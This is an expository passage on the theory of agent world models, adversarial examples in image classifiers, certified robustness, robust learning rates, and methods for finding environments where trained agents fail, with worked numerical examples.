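A goal with 100 attempts has a depth of 201. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.048 at that depth and about 0.005 at a depth of 20,001. For any δ below 1, the bound falls to zero as n grows, so even an agent with a high failure rate needs an accurate model if that rate holds for very deep goals. The agent may still know little about rare events, because if p is 0.001, the bound at a depth of 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability itself.

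Besides the earlier conditions on the environment, the theorem assumes that the agent doesn't randomise. It doesn't apply to an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its first action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

As with the causal theorem, an agent without an accurate model must fail on some goal. But an agent with an accurate model may fail too. In Richens and colleagues' experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely on some goals at every depth tested. The theorem thus guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of their models, yet the models recovered from their policies had low average errors, which fell in proportion to 1/√n. A complete failure on one goal is therefore poor evidence that an agent doesn't understand its environment.

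A model that is good enough for every goal may also be inadequate after a shift. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs only the transition probabilities to plan for any goal, but that these probabilities do not determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent might plan perfectly in a world with humidifiers and coughs and still predict wrongly after the landlord intervenes.

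Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions, so that agents may randomise and see only part of the environment, and shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough. For agents that randomise, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound is looser. With 100 attempts, p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.074 instead of 0.048.

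The result for randomising agents also requires δ to be below 1/2, because at δ = 1/2 an agent can meet the standard with choices that contain no information about p. Suppose an agent flips a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" and then carries out its choice perfectly. The probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1, so the agent succeeds exactly half the time, which is at least half the best possible probability.

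### Small weaknesses in long tasks

Lu and colleagues doubt that any realistic agent could keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on all goals, however deep. Their proposition concerns deterministic *Markovian* policies, which choose each action using only the goal and the current state. They state that for any such policy that is not optimal, and any δ below 1, there is some goal on which the policy's probability of success is less than (1 − δ) times the best possible.

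The proof takes a goal on which the policy does slightly worse than the best policy and requires the agent to achieve it N times, returning to the starting point after each success. If the policy succeeds 99 per cent as often as the best policy on the single goal, it succeeds at most 0.99^N times as often on the repeated one. This bound is just under 1/2 at N = 69 and below 1/10 at N = 230. If the policy succeeds 99.9 per cent as often on the single goal, the bound first falls below 1/2 at N = 693.

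However, this argument assumes that the agent carries out each repetition exactly as it would carry out the single goal. The definition of a policy does not guarantee this, because the whole goal is part of the policy's input. The agent could perform badly when asked to do something once and perfectly when asked to do it 69 times.

The conclusion is nevertheless true of deterministic Markovian policies, for a simpler reason. Suppose the goal is to visit a room and press a red button, then return and press a green one. A policy without memory takes the same action whenever it is in the room, so it never presses both buttons. An agent that remembers its first visit can always succeed. Every deterministic Markovian policy therefore fails completely on this goal, which has depth two, even though no small errors compound.

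Neither argument applies to an agent that remembers which sub-goals it has completed. Such an agent could succeed 99 per cent as often as possible on one particular goal and be optimal on all the others, including those that repeat the first. Its failure rate would then be at most 0.01 on every goal, although it would not be optimal. This example is contrived, and a real agent would probably repeat its mistakes. For real agents, the calculation with 0.99 is a reasonable warning about long tasks in which a single mistake is final. It does not apply when the agent can retry after each failure, because an agent that succeeds in 99 per cent of its attempts would then need only about 70 attempts on average to complete 69 sub-goals.

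The compounding also depends on measuring failure by a ratio. If the best policy succeeds only half the time on each repetition, its probability of succeeding 69 times in a row is about 2 × 10^(−21). An agent with half that probability has a failure rate of 1/2, but its regret is negligible.

The proposition does not undermine the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because their proof uses only a small set of goals of limited depth. An agent may do well on those and fail on much deeper ones.

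### Testing what an agent knows about one transition

Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's knowledge by testing one *transition* at a time, where a transition is one state, one action and one possible next state. Many tasks depend on a few critical steps, such as opening a locked door, and a wrong belief about a corridor the agent never uses may do no harm.

As before, let p be the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The agent has to choose between two tasks, each with n attempts. One requires exactly r of the attempts to lead to s′, and the other requires exactly r + 1. The second is more likely to succeed if p is greater than (r + 1)/(n + 1). As r increases from 0, an optimal agent therefore chooses the second task at first and then switches to the first. If the switch comes at r*, the estimate of p is

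(r* + 0.5)/(n + 1).

With n = 100 and p = 0.3, an optimal agent switches at r* = 30, which gives an estimate of about 0.302. If the agent's failure rate on these tasks is at most δ, and δ is below 1/2, the error is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

The new bound is about 0.007 for δ = 0.01, while the earlier theorem gives about 0.046 for the same δ and number of attempts. For extremely long tasks the new bound is larger, because the earlier one shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the new one never falls below δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ), or about 0.002 in this example.

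To issue a certificate, the tester checks whether the true value of p is compatible with the agent's choices, so the tester must already know p, perhaps from a simulator or records of past use. The procedure is therefore useful for auditing an agent, but not for learning about an unfamiliar environment. The tester also checks only the agent's first action in each task, so an agent that chose correctly and then did nothing would pass.

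Without an independent check of this kind, we cannot tell from an agent's behaviour alone whether a poor result comes from a wrong model of the world or from bad planning. Suppose an agent fails at a set of goals. Lu and colleagues prove that any model in which the same behaviour would count as competent must be wrong about at least one transition. For example, suppose the best policy always achieves the goals within 10 steps, the agent achieves them less than half as often, and "competent" means a failure rate of at most 0.1. The model must then misstate the distribution over next states by more than 0.02 for some state and action.

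In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, Lu and colleagues trained ten agents on limited data and then tested their transitions. The error on certified transitions fell as n increased, while the error on the others stayed high. This is partly because the procedure uses the true probabilities to decide which transitions to keep.

An experiment in a maze with 625 states is more informative. When the task required a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently took near-optimal routes. When it required a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. This is only one pair of tasks, but it suggests that certificates can help predict where an agent will do well.

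A certificate applies only to the probability used in the test. If the door's lock later starts to stick, the agent may keep choosing as if the door still opened easily. Someone would then have to measure the new probability and repeat the test.

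## Adversarial examples and the claim that they are inevitable

The landlord who installed humidifiers and the hospital that replaced its scanner caused errors by accident, but an attacker can choose the change that does the most harm. An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly so that a model errs on it although a human would not. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and separately Battista Biggio and colleagues, showed that a classifier can mislabel an image after changes that are often too small for people to notice.

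Several papers have since argued that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples when its inputs have enough dimensions. The theorems are sound, but they rest on assumptions that photographs do not seem to meet.

### How robust the best classifiers are

A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker may change every number by up to 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every allowed change, so it takes the worst case over changes to each image and then averages over images.

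Nobody can try every change, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. The result is an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed where these did not. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a standard set of four attacks. In April 2026 it listed these results, among others:

| Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
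| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading network mislabels about 6 per cent of images without any attack, and attacks can make it mislabel another 20 per cent. The second-placed network labelled 75.28 per cent of images correctly under the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10 per cent.

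*Adversarial training* searches for the allowed change to each training image that most increases the network's loss, then adjusts the network to do better on the changed image. The leading model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from 2024, combined a large network with 300 million synthetic training images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026), published a month later, counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, none newer than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may simply be submitting fewer models. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was only 42.66 per cent.

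### Why high dimension seems to make errors unavoidable

Many other defences looked successful until someone designed an attack against them. This pattern led Shafahi, Huang and colleagues to look for a mathematical reason in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018). Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody gave a more general argument in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), and Elvis Dohmatob and others proved related limits. All these arguments use *concentration of measure*, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any region that is not too small.

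On an ordinary globe the size of the Earth, a round patch covering 1 per cent of the surface reaches about 11 degrees from its centre. To cover 99 per cent, the patch would have to extend another 157 degrees, or about 17,500 kilometres. On a sphere with the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, a patch covering 1 per cent would have to extend only about 535 kilometres to cover 99 per cent.

To see why, take a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions and choose a random point on it. Its height above the equator is one of its n coordinates. The squares of all n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and the typical height is about 1/√n. With n = 3,072, this is 0.018. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies in a thin band around the equator, whichever direction we call "up".

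Now suppose that a classifier errs on 1 per cent of the sphere, and that its errors form a cap around the north pole. Heights follow a bell curve almost exactly, so the cap begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, and 99 per cent of all points lie above a line 2.33 standard deviations below it. The attacker can move any of these points into the cap by covering at most

(2.33 + 2.33)/√n ≈ 4.65/√3,072 ≈ 0.084.

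Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, so 0.084 is a small step. The step would be 0.012 for images with 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528 numbers.

If the errors don't form a cap, at least as many points lie within 0.084 of an error. This is because, by the isoperimetric inequality, a cap has the smallest neighbourhood of all regions with the same area.

The calculation has two steps of 2.33 standard deviations each. The first takes the attacker from 1 per cent of the sphere to half of it, and the second from half to 99 per cent. Mahloujifar and colleagues use the same two steps for any space with enough concentration, including those where the shape with the smallest neighbourhood is unknown.

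The result is stronger than most of the impossibility theorems in earlier sections because it shows more than the existence of some bad input for each classifier. If the data are spread evenly over the sphere, almost every input the classifier will meet has a bad input close by, even though the classifier errs on only 1 per cent of inputs when nobody tampers with them.

### What the theorems assume

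The argument assumes that the classifier already makes some errors. This is easy to accept, because reducing the error rate helps very little. If the classifier errs on only one point in a million, the attacker needs to move 99 per cent of points by at most 0.128 instead of 0.084.

Shafahi and colleagues do without this assumption. They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere, and count any move that takes a member of that class into a region with a different label. The other labels together cover at least half of the sphere, so they are close to almost everything. Let V be the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. An input from the class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of a different label with probability at least

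1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.084, this is about 1 − 0.000012V. If the class is spread evenly, V is 1 and the probability is over 99.99 per cent.

This version applies even to a classifier that labels every point on the sphere correctly. For such a classifier, the changed input belongs to another class, and a person who knew the classes would also change their answer. The theorem shows that the classes lie close together. This is a different problem from the one with photographs, where a person sees no change.

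Both versions assume that the data are spread out. In the formula, the guarantee disappears once the density V exceeds about 81,000. In 3,072 dimensions, a class spread evenly over a cap only 4.4 degrees short of a hemisphere is already that dense, because nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator.

The way we measure distance matters too. Shafahi and colleagues also prove a theorem for images whose pixel values fill the whole range from 0 to 1. It works well for Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, but they concede that it is weak when the limit applies to each pixel value separately, as on RobustBench. Suppose that all pixel values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and that a classifier errs whenever one particular value exceeds 0.95. It errs on 5 per cent of inputs. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255 can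 make it err only when that value exceeds about 0.919, which is true of 8.1 per cent of inputs. So adversarial examples are not inevitable under a per-pixel limit, even when the data fill the whole space.

### How much room real images leave

The argument applies only if photographs are spread out enough, which has to be measured. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) looked for regions that contain a given share of the images in a data set but have as few other images as possible nearby. They searched among *half-spaces*, regions on one side of a flat boundary.

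For instance, images above a certain average brightness form a half-space. Changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 changes the average brightness by at most 0.031. If average brightness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12, the brightest 5 per cent of images, together with the images an attacker could brighten enough to join them, make up only 8.3 per cent of all images. A classifier that erred only on the brightest 5 per cent would then have a robust accuracy of 91.7 per cent.

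Prescott and colleagues used the best half-spaces they could find to estimate that concentration allows a robust accuracy above 93 per cent on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. The best earlier estimate was about 82 per cent. The leading network's robust accuracy is only 73.71 per cent, so concentration cannot explain most of its errors under attack.

The estimate shows that errors could be arranged so that few images are near them, not that anyone can build a classifier with 93 per cent robust accuracy. Such a classifier would also have to get all the other images right, and Prescott and colleagues note that finding one may be much harder.

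Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the space. They call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure makes robustness harder, while this property makes it possible. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, use the clearer word *localised*.

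The proof relies on how quickly a high-dimensional region shrinks when we remove its outer layer. An input is safe from changes of length ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. Suppose that this region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and that ε is 0.01. The safe inputs lie in a ball of radius 0.99, whose share of the original volume is

0.99^3,072 ≈ 4 × 10^(−14).

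If most inputs are safe, most of the data must lie in that tiny share of the volume.

Localised data do not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which shows that a robust classifier exists if the regions of different classes are well separated. In one of their examples on the sphere, the first class lies entirely within 0.1 of a fixed point, and the second is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In 3,072 dimensions, almost all of the rest is about a quarter-turn, or 1.57, from the fixed point. A boundary at a distance of 0.8 from that point therefore gives the right label for virtually every input after any move shorter than 0.7. This is more than eight times the 0.084 that defeats a classifier with 1 per cent error when the data fill the sphere.

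Human vision is the best evidence that photographs allow a robust classifier. Pal and colleagues describe human robustness as very good but imperfect, and people can recognise a cat in altered images that a network classifies as a truck. If people are robust in the sense of the theorem, photographs must be localised. Human vision shows that some physical system can do the task well, but not that current training methods can produce one. People also have not faced attacks designed with full knowledge of their brains.

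A high robust accuracy can also be uninformative. If 95 per cent of the pictures show dogs and 5 per cent show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust accuracy of 95 per cent. Pal and colleagues use this example to show that the data need to meet very few conditions for a classifier to be robust if it may ignore its input.

### Does resolution make attacks easier?

If the theorems explain why real networks fail, larger images should be easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging images of handwritten digits, replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. A classifier can average each block and classify the resulting small image. With blocks b pixels wide, it can withstand changes b times as long as it could on the original images, which is the same average change per pixel. Extra dimensions therefore do no harm by themselves, and Shafahi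 and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters more.

Real high-resolution photographs, unlike enlarged digits, contain new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced large photographs to a series of smaller sizes and compared them. They found that as resolution rose, image classes became more localised and the volume they occupied shrank exponentially, which contradicts the main assumption of the inevitability theorems. Yet attacks on many kinds of network, including some trained for robustness, needed less distortion to succeed at higher resolutions, as the theorems would suggest.

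The prediction was right even though it rested on a wrong assumption, so something else must make large images easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. They also found that forcing a network to give a particular wrong label takes only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and that the difference shrinks as resolution rises.

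### Robust rules can be learned from ordinary amounts of data

Even if a robust classifier exists, a learner has to find it from a limited number of examples. Suppose the learner knows which changes the attacker may make to each input and aims to come within ε of the lowest robust error of any rule in some class. In ordinary learning, without an attacker, a finite VC dimension is what makes this kind of guarantee possible. In 2019 Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved that a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning too, but the number of examples in their guarantee could grow exponentially with the VC dimension d.

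Two papers removed this gap in 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, showed in August that the number need only grow in proportion to d if some rule in the class has no robust error. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved the same in September by a different method, and also found the best possible rate when every rule makes some errors. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner needs a number of examples of the order of

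(d + ln(1/δ))/ε if some rule has no robust error, and

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² otherwise.

With d = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, these rates give about 2,100 and 42,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. Both rates match those for learning without an attacker and hold for every set of allowed changes.

The obvious method, picking the rule with the fewest robust errors on the training data, fails for some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, however many examples there are. Any other method that has to output a single rule from the class also fails for these classes. Both 2026 papers instead use *bagging*. The learner draws many random subsets of the training data, picks the best robust rule for each subset, and classifies new inputs by a vote among these rules.

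Voting helps because an attacker has to find one change that fools most of the rules at once. Suppose there are 101 rules and 101 possible changes to an image, and each rule is wrong about a different one of the changed images. The attacker can fool any single rule, but 100 of the 101 rules are right about each changed image, so the vote is always correct.

As in ordinary learning, the guarantee is only as good as the best rule in the class. The number of training runs can also be very large. Montasser proved that some classes with VC dimension d require at least 2^(d+1) − 1 runs, or 2,047 when d is 10, though many natural classes need far fewer. Each run must find the rule with the fewest robust errors on its subset, which adversarial training of a neural network can only approximate.

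Practice has been less encouraging than the theory. Networks often learn to withstand attacks on their training images but remain vulnerable to attacks on new ones. Hanneke and Shaeiri also point out that, for particular data distributions, researchers have proved that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. This is compatible with the new rates because they concern the worst distribution, where ordinary learning is already hard.

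### Why trained networks remain vulnerable

One explanation, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, is that networks rely on features that predict the label well but are easy to change. Suppose that each pixel value averages 0.01 above some reference level in pictures of cats and 0.01 below it in pictures of dogs, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single value barely helps to tell cats from dogs, but the average of 3,072 values has a standard deviation of only 0.0036, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.7 per cent of the time. An attacker who lowers every value in a cat picture by 8/255 moves its average from 0.01 above the reference level to about 0.021 below it, which makes the classifier wrong almost every time.

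Suppose the shape of the ears identifies the animal only 95 per cent of the time, but small changes to pixels don't affect it. Ordinary training favours the pixel average because it gives fewer errors on unchanged images, while adversarial training favours the ears. On this account, vulnerability comes from what we reward networks for, and the fragile features are real patterns in the data. The RobustBench results in the table fit this explanation, since the ordinary network is slightly more accurate than the leader on unchanged images but has no robust accuracy. Other explanations would fit these figures too.

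Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. For each class, they consider the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. They sample this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the probability passes 0.9. These images can still look like noise to a person.

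They then estimated how many dimensions the set has. One of their measures, the *participation ratio*, counts the directions in which images vary substantially. If images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The other measure compares each image's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower limit for large sets. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, where the maximum is 3,072, they found:

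| Measure | Photographs of one class | Images the network assigns to one class |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Nearest neighbours | about 20 | at least 500 |

If the network's "cat" set extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to it. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid. As its dimension rises from near 0 to 3,072, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50. For comparison, the average squared distance between two random images is 512.

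However, the simplified model does not account for actual attacks. A change of 8/255 in every pixel value has a squared length of only about 3, far less than 50. The comparison in the table is also not quite like for like, because photographs of cats are only some of the images a person would recognise as a cat. The sampling begins with noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, so some of the measured variation may be left over from the starting images. There is some support for this from a network that matches images with text, in which the set for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the set for a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom".

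Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional sets tended to have higher robust accuracy. This supports their prediction but does not show that either causes the other, since adversarial training might change both. Robust networks are also less confident, typically giving a correct label a probability of 60 to 70 per cent, whereas ordinary networks often give it 95 per cent or more. Requiring 90 per cent therefore selects unusually clear examples for the robust networks, which alone might lower the measured dimension. The sets of the most robust networks still had far more dimensions than the photographs, except in a few classes where the dimensions were close. Images sampled from the sets for those classes looked more like real photographs.

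Both explanations could be true. A network that relies on thousands of faint patterns will accept many images that contain those patterns but nothing a person would recognise. Neither explanation implies that every possible classifier has this weakness.

### Certificates for individual inputs

Attacks can only show that a network is vulnerable, so some researchers have looked for proofs of robustness. For one older network on RobustBench, such a proof covers 32.24 per cent of the test images, and attacks fail on 32.64 per cent. The network's true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. But it labels only 44.73 per cent of unchanged images correctly, less than half as many as the top-ranked network.

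*Randomised smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues analysed in 2019, works with any classifier. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on them, and outputs the most common label. A small change to the input can have only a limited effect on this output, because the noisy copies of the original and changed inputs overlap heavily.

Suppose that the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, and that a share p of all possible noisy copies get the most common label. The label is most fragile if the boundary of its region is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. After a move of Euclidean length r, the share is then

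Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell curve gives a value less than z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For any other boundary or direction, the share is at least this large. The label keeps its majority as long as the share stays above one half, which is true of every r smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. No attack that changes the input by less than 0.64 can alter the answer.

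In practice, p has to be estimated. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the true share might be slightly below 0.9, and allowing for this at 99 per cent confidence reduces the radius to about 0.58. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the radius is only about 1.3.

A change of length 0.64 can alter one pixel value by 0.64 or all 3,072 of them by about 3/255 each. RobustBench allows changes as long as 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 does not cover all of them. To reach 1.74 with the same noise, the most common label would need a share of about 99.98 per cent. Doubling the noise would lower the required share to about 96 per cent but make the images harder to recognise.

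Many harmless changes also fall outside the radius. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel makes almost no difference to a person, but if it changes the pixel values by a root mean square of 0.05, the change has a length of about 2.8, more than four times the radius. Rotations, shadows and a different camera can easily produce longer changes. The classifier may still handle these changes well, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

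Pal and colleagues developed certificates that use the structure of the data to cover larger changes in some directions. They assume that each class lies close to a flat surface with few dimensions. The classifier can largely ignore even a large change if it leads away from all these surfaces. On handwritten digits, their method and randomised smoothing each certified some changes that the other did not.

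A certificate applies to a single input, wherever that input came from, so unlike a guarantee about average error, it remains valid after a distribution shift. Fewer of the new inputs may have a useful radius, however. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius, so a wrong answer can be certified too. If a smoothed classifier labels 90 per cent of the noisy copies of a cat picture "dog", that answer gets the same radius of 0.64 as a correct one would.

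## Finding the environment in which an agent fails

A successful attack on an image classifier produces an actual image that the classifier gets wrong, and anyone with a copy of the classifier can check it. Most theorems about failing agents don't provide such concrete examples. The finite-sample theorem proves that every learner has a bad concept but does not identify one, and the diagonal construction identifies a bad sequence only for somebody who can run the predictor. Showing that an agent fails somewhere can therefore mean either proving that a bad environment exists or producing one, and producing one may be infeasible in practice. A tester who searches and finds nothing also learns something, but how much depends on the search method.

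### Random testing

The simplest method is to run the agent in environments drawn at random from some distribution. If the agent fails with probability p in each run, the probability of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5 per cent when

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and therefore p ≈ 3/N.

After N clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1 per cent, or about 0.15 per cent at 99 per cent confidence.

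Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, says that a count of zero doesn't show that a drug lacks the effect. It recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to agents. A run that stops after 100 steps can't reveal a failure at step 1,000, and a tester who checks only whether a robot reached the door won't notice that it broke a vase on the way.

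The limit also holds only for the distribution that produced the runs. If the agent is used on a distribution at a total variation distance of 0.1 from that one, its failure rate could be as high as 10.1 per cent.

Confirming a very low failure rate takes a lot of testing. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a self-driving car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95 per cent confident that its car has less than one accident per 100 million miles, the company would need to drive about 300 million miles without an accident. This would take a hundred cars almost seven years, driving day and night at 50 miles per hour.

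Random testing can easily miss a failure. Uesato and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots to stand without falling, using about 300,000 practice runs, or episodes. A typical trained robot still fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have a 91 per cent chance of seeing no fall. Even a test as long as the training would miss the problem about 6.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers tried to pick the most reliable of 50 such robots by random testing, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36.

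### Concentrating on likely failures

A tester can save time by starting with the situations most likely to make the agent fail, but an agent that rarely fails provides few examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. Their search drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

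Finding a failure this way took 33 episodes instead of 110,000 for the typical humanoid, and 5 instead of about 1,000 for a simulated racing car. For the humanoid, the whole procedure was about 61 times faster than random testing, even including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find one fall.

Finding a failure quickly does not show how often the agent fails, because the search favours hard cases. A tester can correct for this by giving less weight to failures in the cases that the search favoured more. Suppose 1 per cent of racetracks have hairpin bends, but the tester chooses 1,000 test tracks so that half have them. Hairpin tracks are then 50 times as common in the test as among all racetracks, so each crash on one counts as 1/50 of a crash. Ten crashes on hairpins and none elsewhere give an estimated failure rate of 0.2 in 1,000,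 or 1 in 5,000. With this kind of correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence.

The estimate is less reliable if the predictor misses a type of failure. In the racetrack example, 500 runs without a failure on ordinary tracks only rule out failure rates above about 0.6 per cent on those tracks, which is thirty times the overall estimate. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures.

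### Levels designed to maximise regret

A search can also cover environments outside the original distribution. *Regret-based environment design*, the approach behind the maze generator of Dennis and colleagues, looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of a comparison policy. This gap is an estimate of the agent's regret. The generator keeps producing levels like those with the largest gaps, and the agent trains on them.

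Apart from random noise, the estimate is never higher than the true regret, because no comparison policy can beat the best policy. But it can be much lower. If neither the agent nor the comparison policy has learned to open doors, both score zero in a maze where the cheese is behind a door, so the estimated regret is zero even though the best policy would reach the cheese. The search therefore misses any weakness the agent shares with its comparison policies.

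In games, failure may depend on a particular combination of level and opponent. Suppose an agent has these regrets:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Opponent A is harder on average, and level 2 is the harder level. Combining them gives a regret of 0.6, but the worst case is opponent B on level 2. MAESTRO, a training method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), therefore searches over opponent-level pairs. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, stores levels where the agent had high regret against that opponent. As training went on, the levels it chose had more walls in a laser-tag game and more sharp bends in a racing game.

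### Searching for many different failures

A search that only maximises regret may return many versions of the same mistake. To avoid this, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, looked for the worst level within each of many categories. They tested TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to control ten players in simulated eleven-a-side football.

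A level consisted of starting positions for the ball and 20 players. The researchers divided the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball was. As comparison policies, they used 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. This gave 160 × 51 = 8,160 slots, each of which could hold one level. After filling some slots with random levels, the search repeated these steps:

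1. Pick a stored level with its comparison policy, and shift the players and the ball by small random amounts.
2. Let the comparison policy play against TiZero from these positions, and let TiZero play against itself. Scoring counts as 1, conceding as −1 and no goal within 128 steps as 0.
3. Estimate TiZero's regret by subtracting its score against itself from the comparison policy's score, and average over four repetitions.
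4. Store the new level if the slot for that ball position and comparison policy is empty or holds a level with lower regret.

On random levels, TiZero did slightly better than the comparison policies. But on about 90 per cent of the levels the search produced, a nominally weaker policy did better. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and struggled to tackle opponents who moved slowly.

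The search kept only the worst level for each slot, so the 90 per cent is not the share of all football positions where TiZero plays badly. Chance also affects the game, and with only four repetitions, some levels probably kept their place because TiZero was unlucky. The experiment shows that a search can find many different failures, but it doesn't estimate how often TiZero would reach such positions in a full match of 3,000 steps.

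### Proving that no failing input exists

Failing to find a bad environment doesn't prove that there is none, but for some neural networks, an exhaustive method can. Many networks consist of units called *ReLUs*, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we know which units have positive inputs, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can check whether any input in that case violates a given rule. But n units allow up to 2^n cases, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

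Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can test a proposed counterexample by running the network once, but no known method finds counterexamples efficiently in every case. Their method, Reluplex, often avoids the worst case by splitting a unit into its active and inactive cases only when it has to.

They applied it to 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs, which advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Developers of earlier versions had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If these were independent samples from real use and all went well, the failure rate would be below about 2 in a million, but bad inputs could still exist. Reluplex can rule them out:

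| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| A distant, much slower aircraft never pushes the score for "clear of conflict" above a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 | about 110 hours |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead | Proved for all 42 networks tested | about 8 hours |
| With large vertical separation and a previous advice of "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found in the one network tested | about 11 hours |

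Simulations had already revealed the problem behind the counterexample. Katz and colleagues also acknowledge that Reluplex rounds numbers, so its proofs are not fully guaranteed to be correct. A proof about the network's advice also doesn't establish that an aircraft following that advice will avoid a collision.

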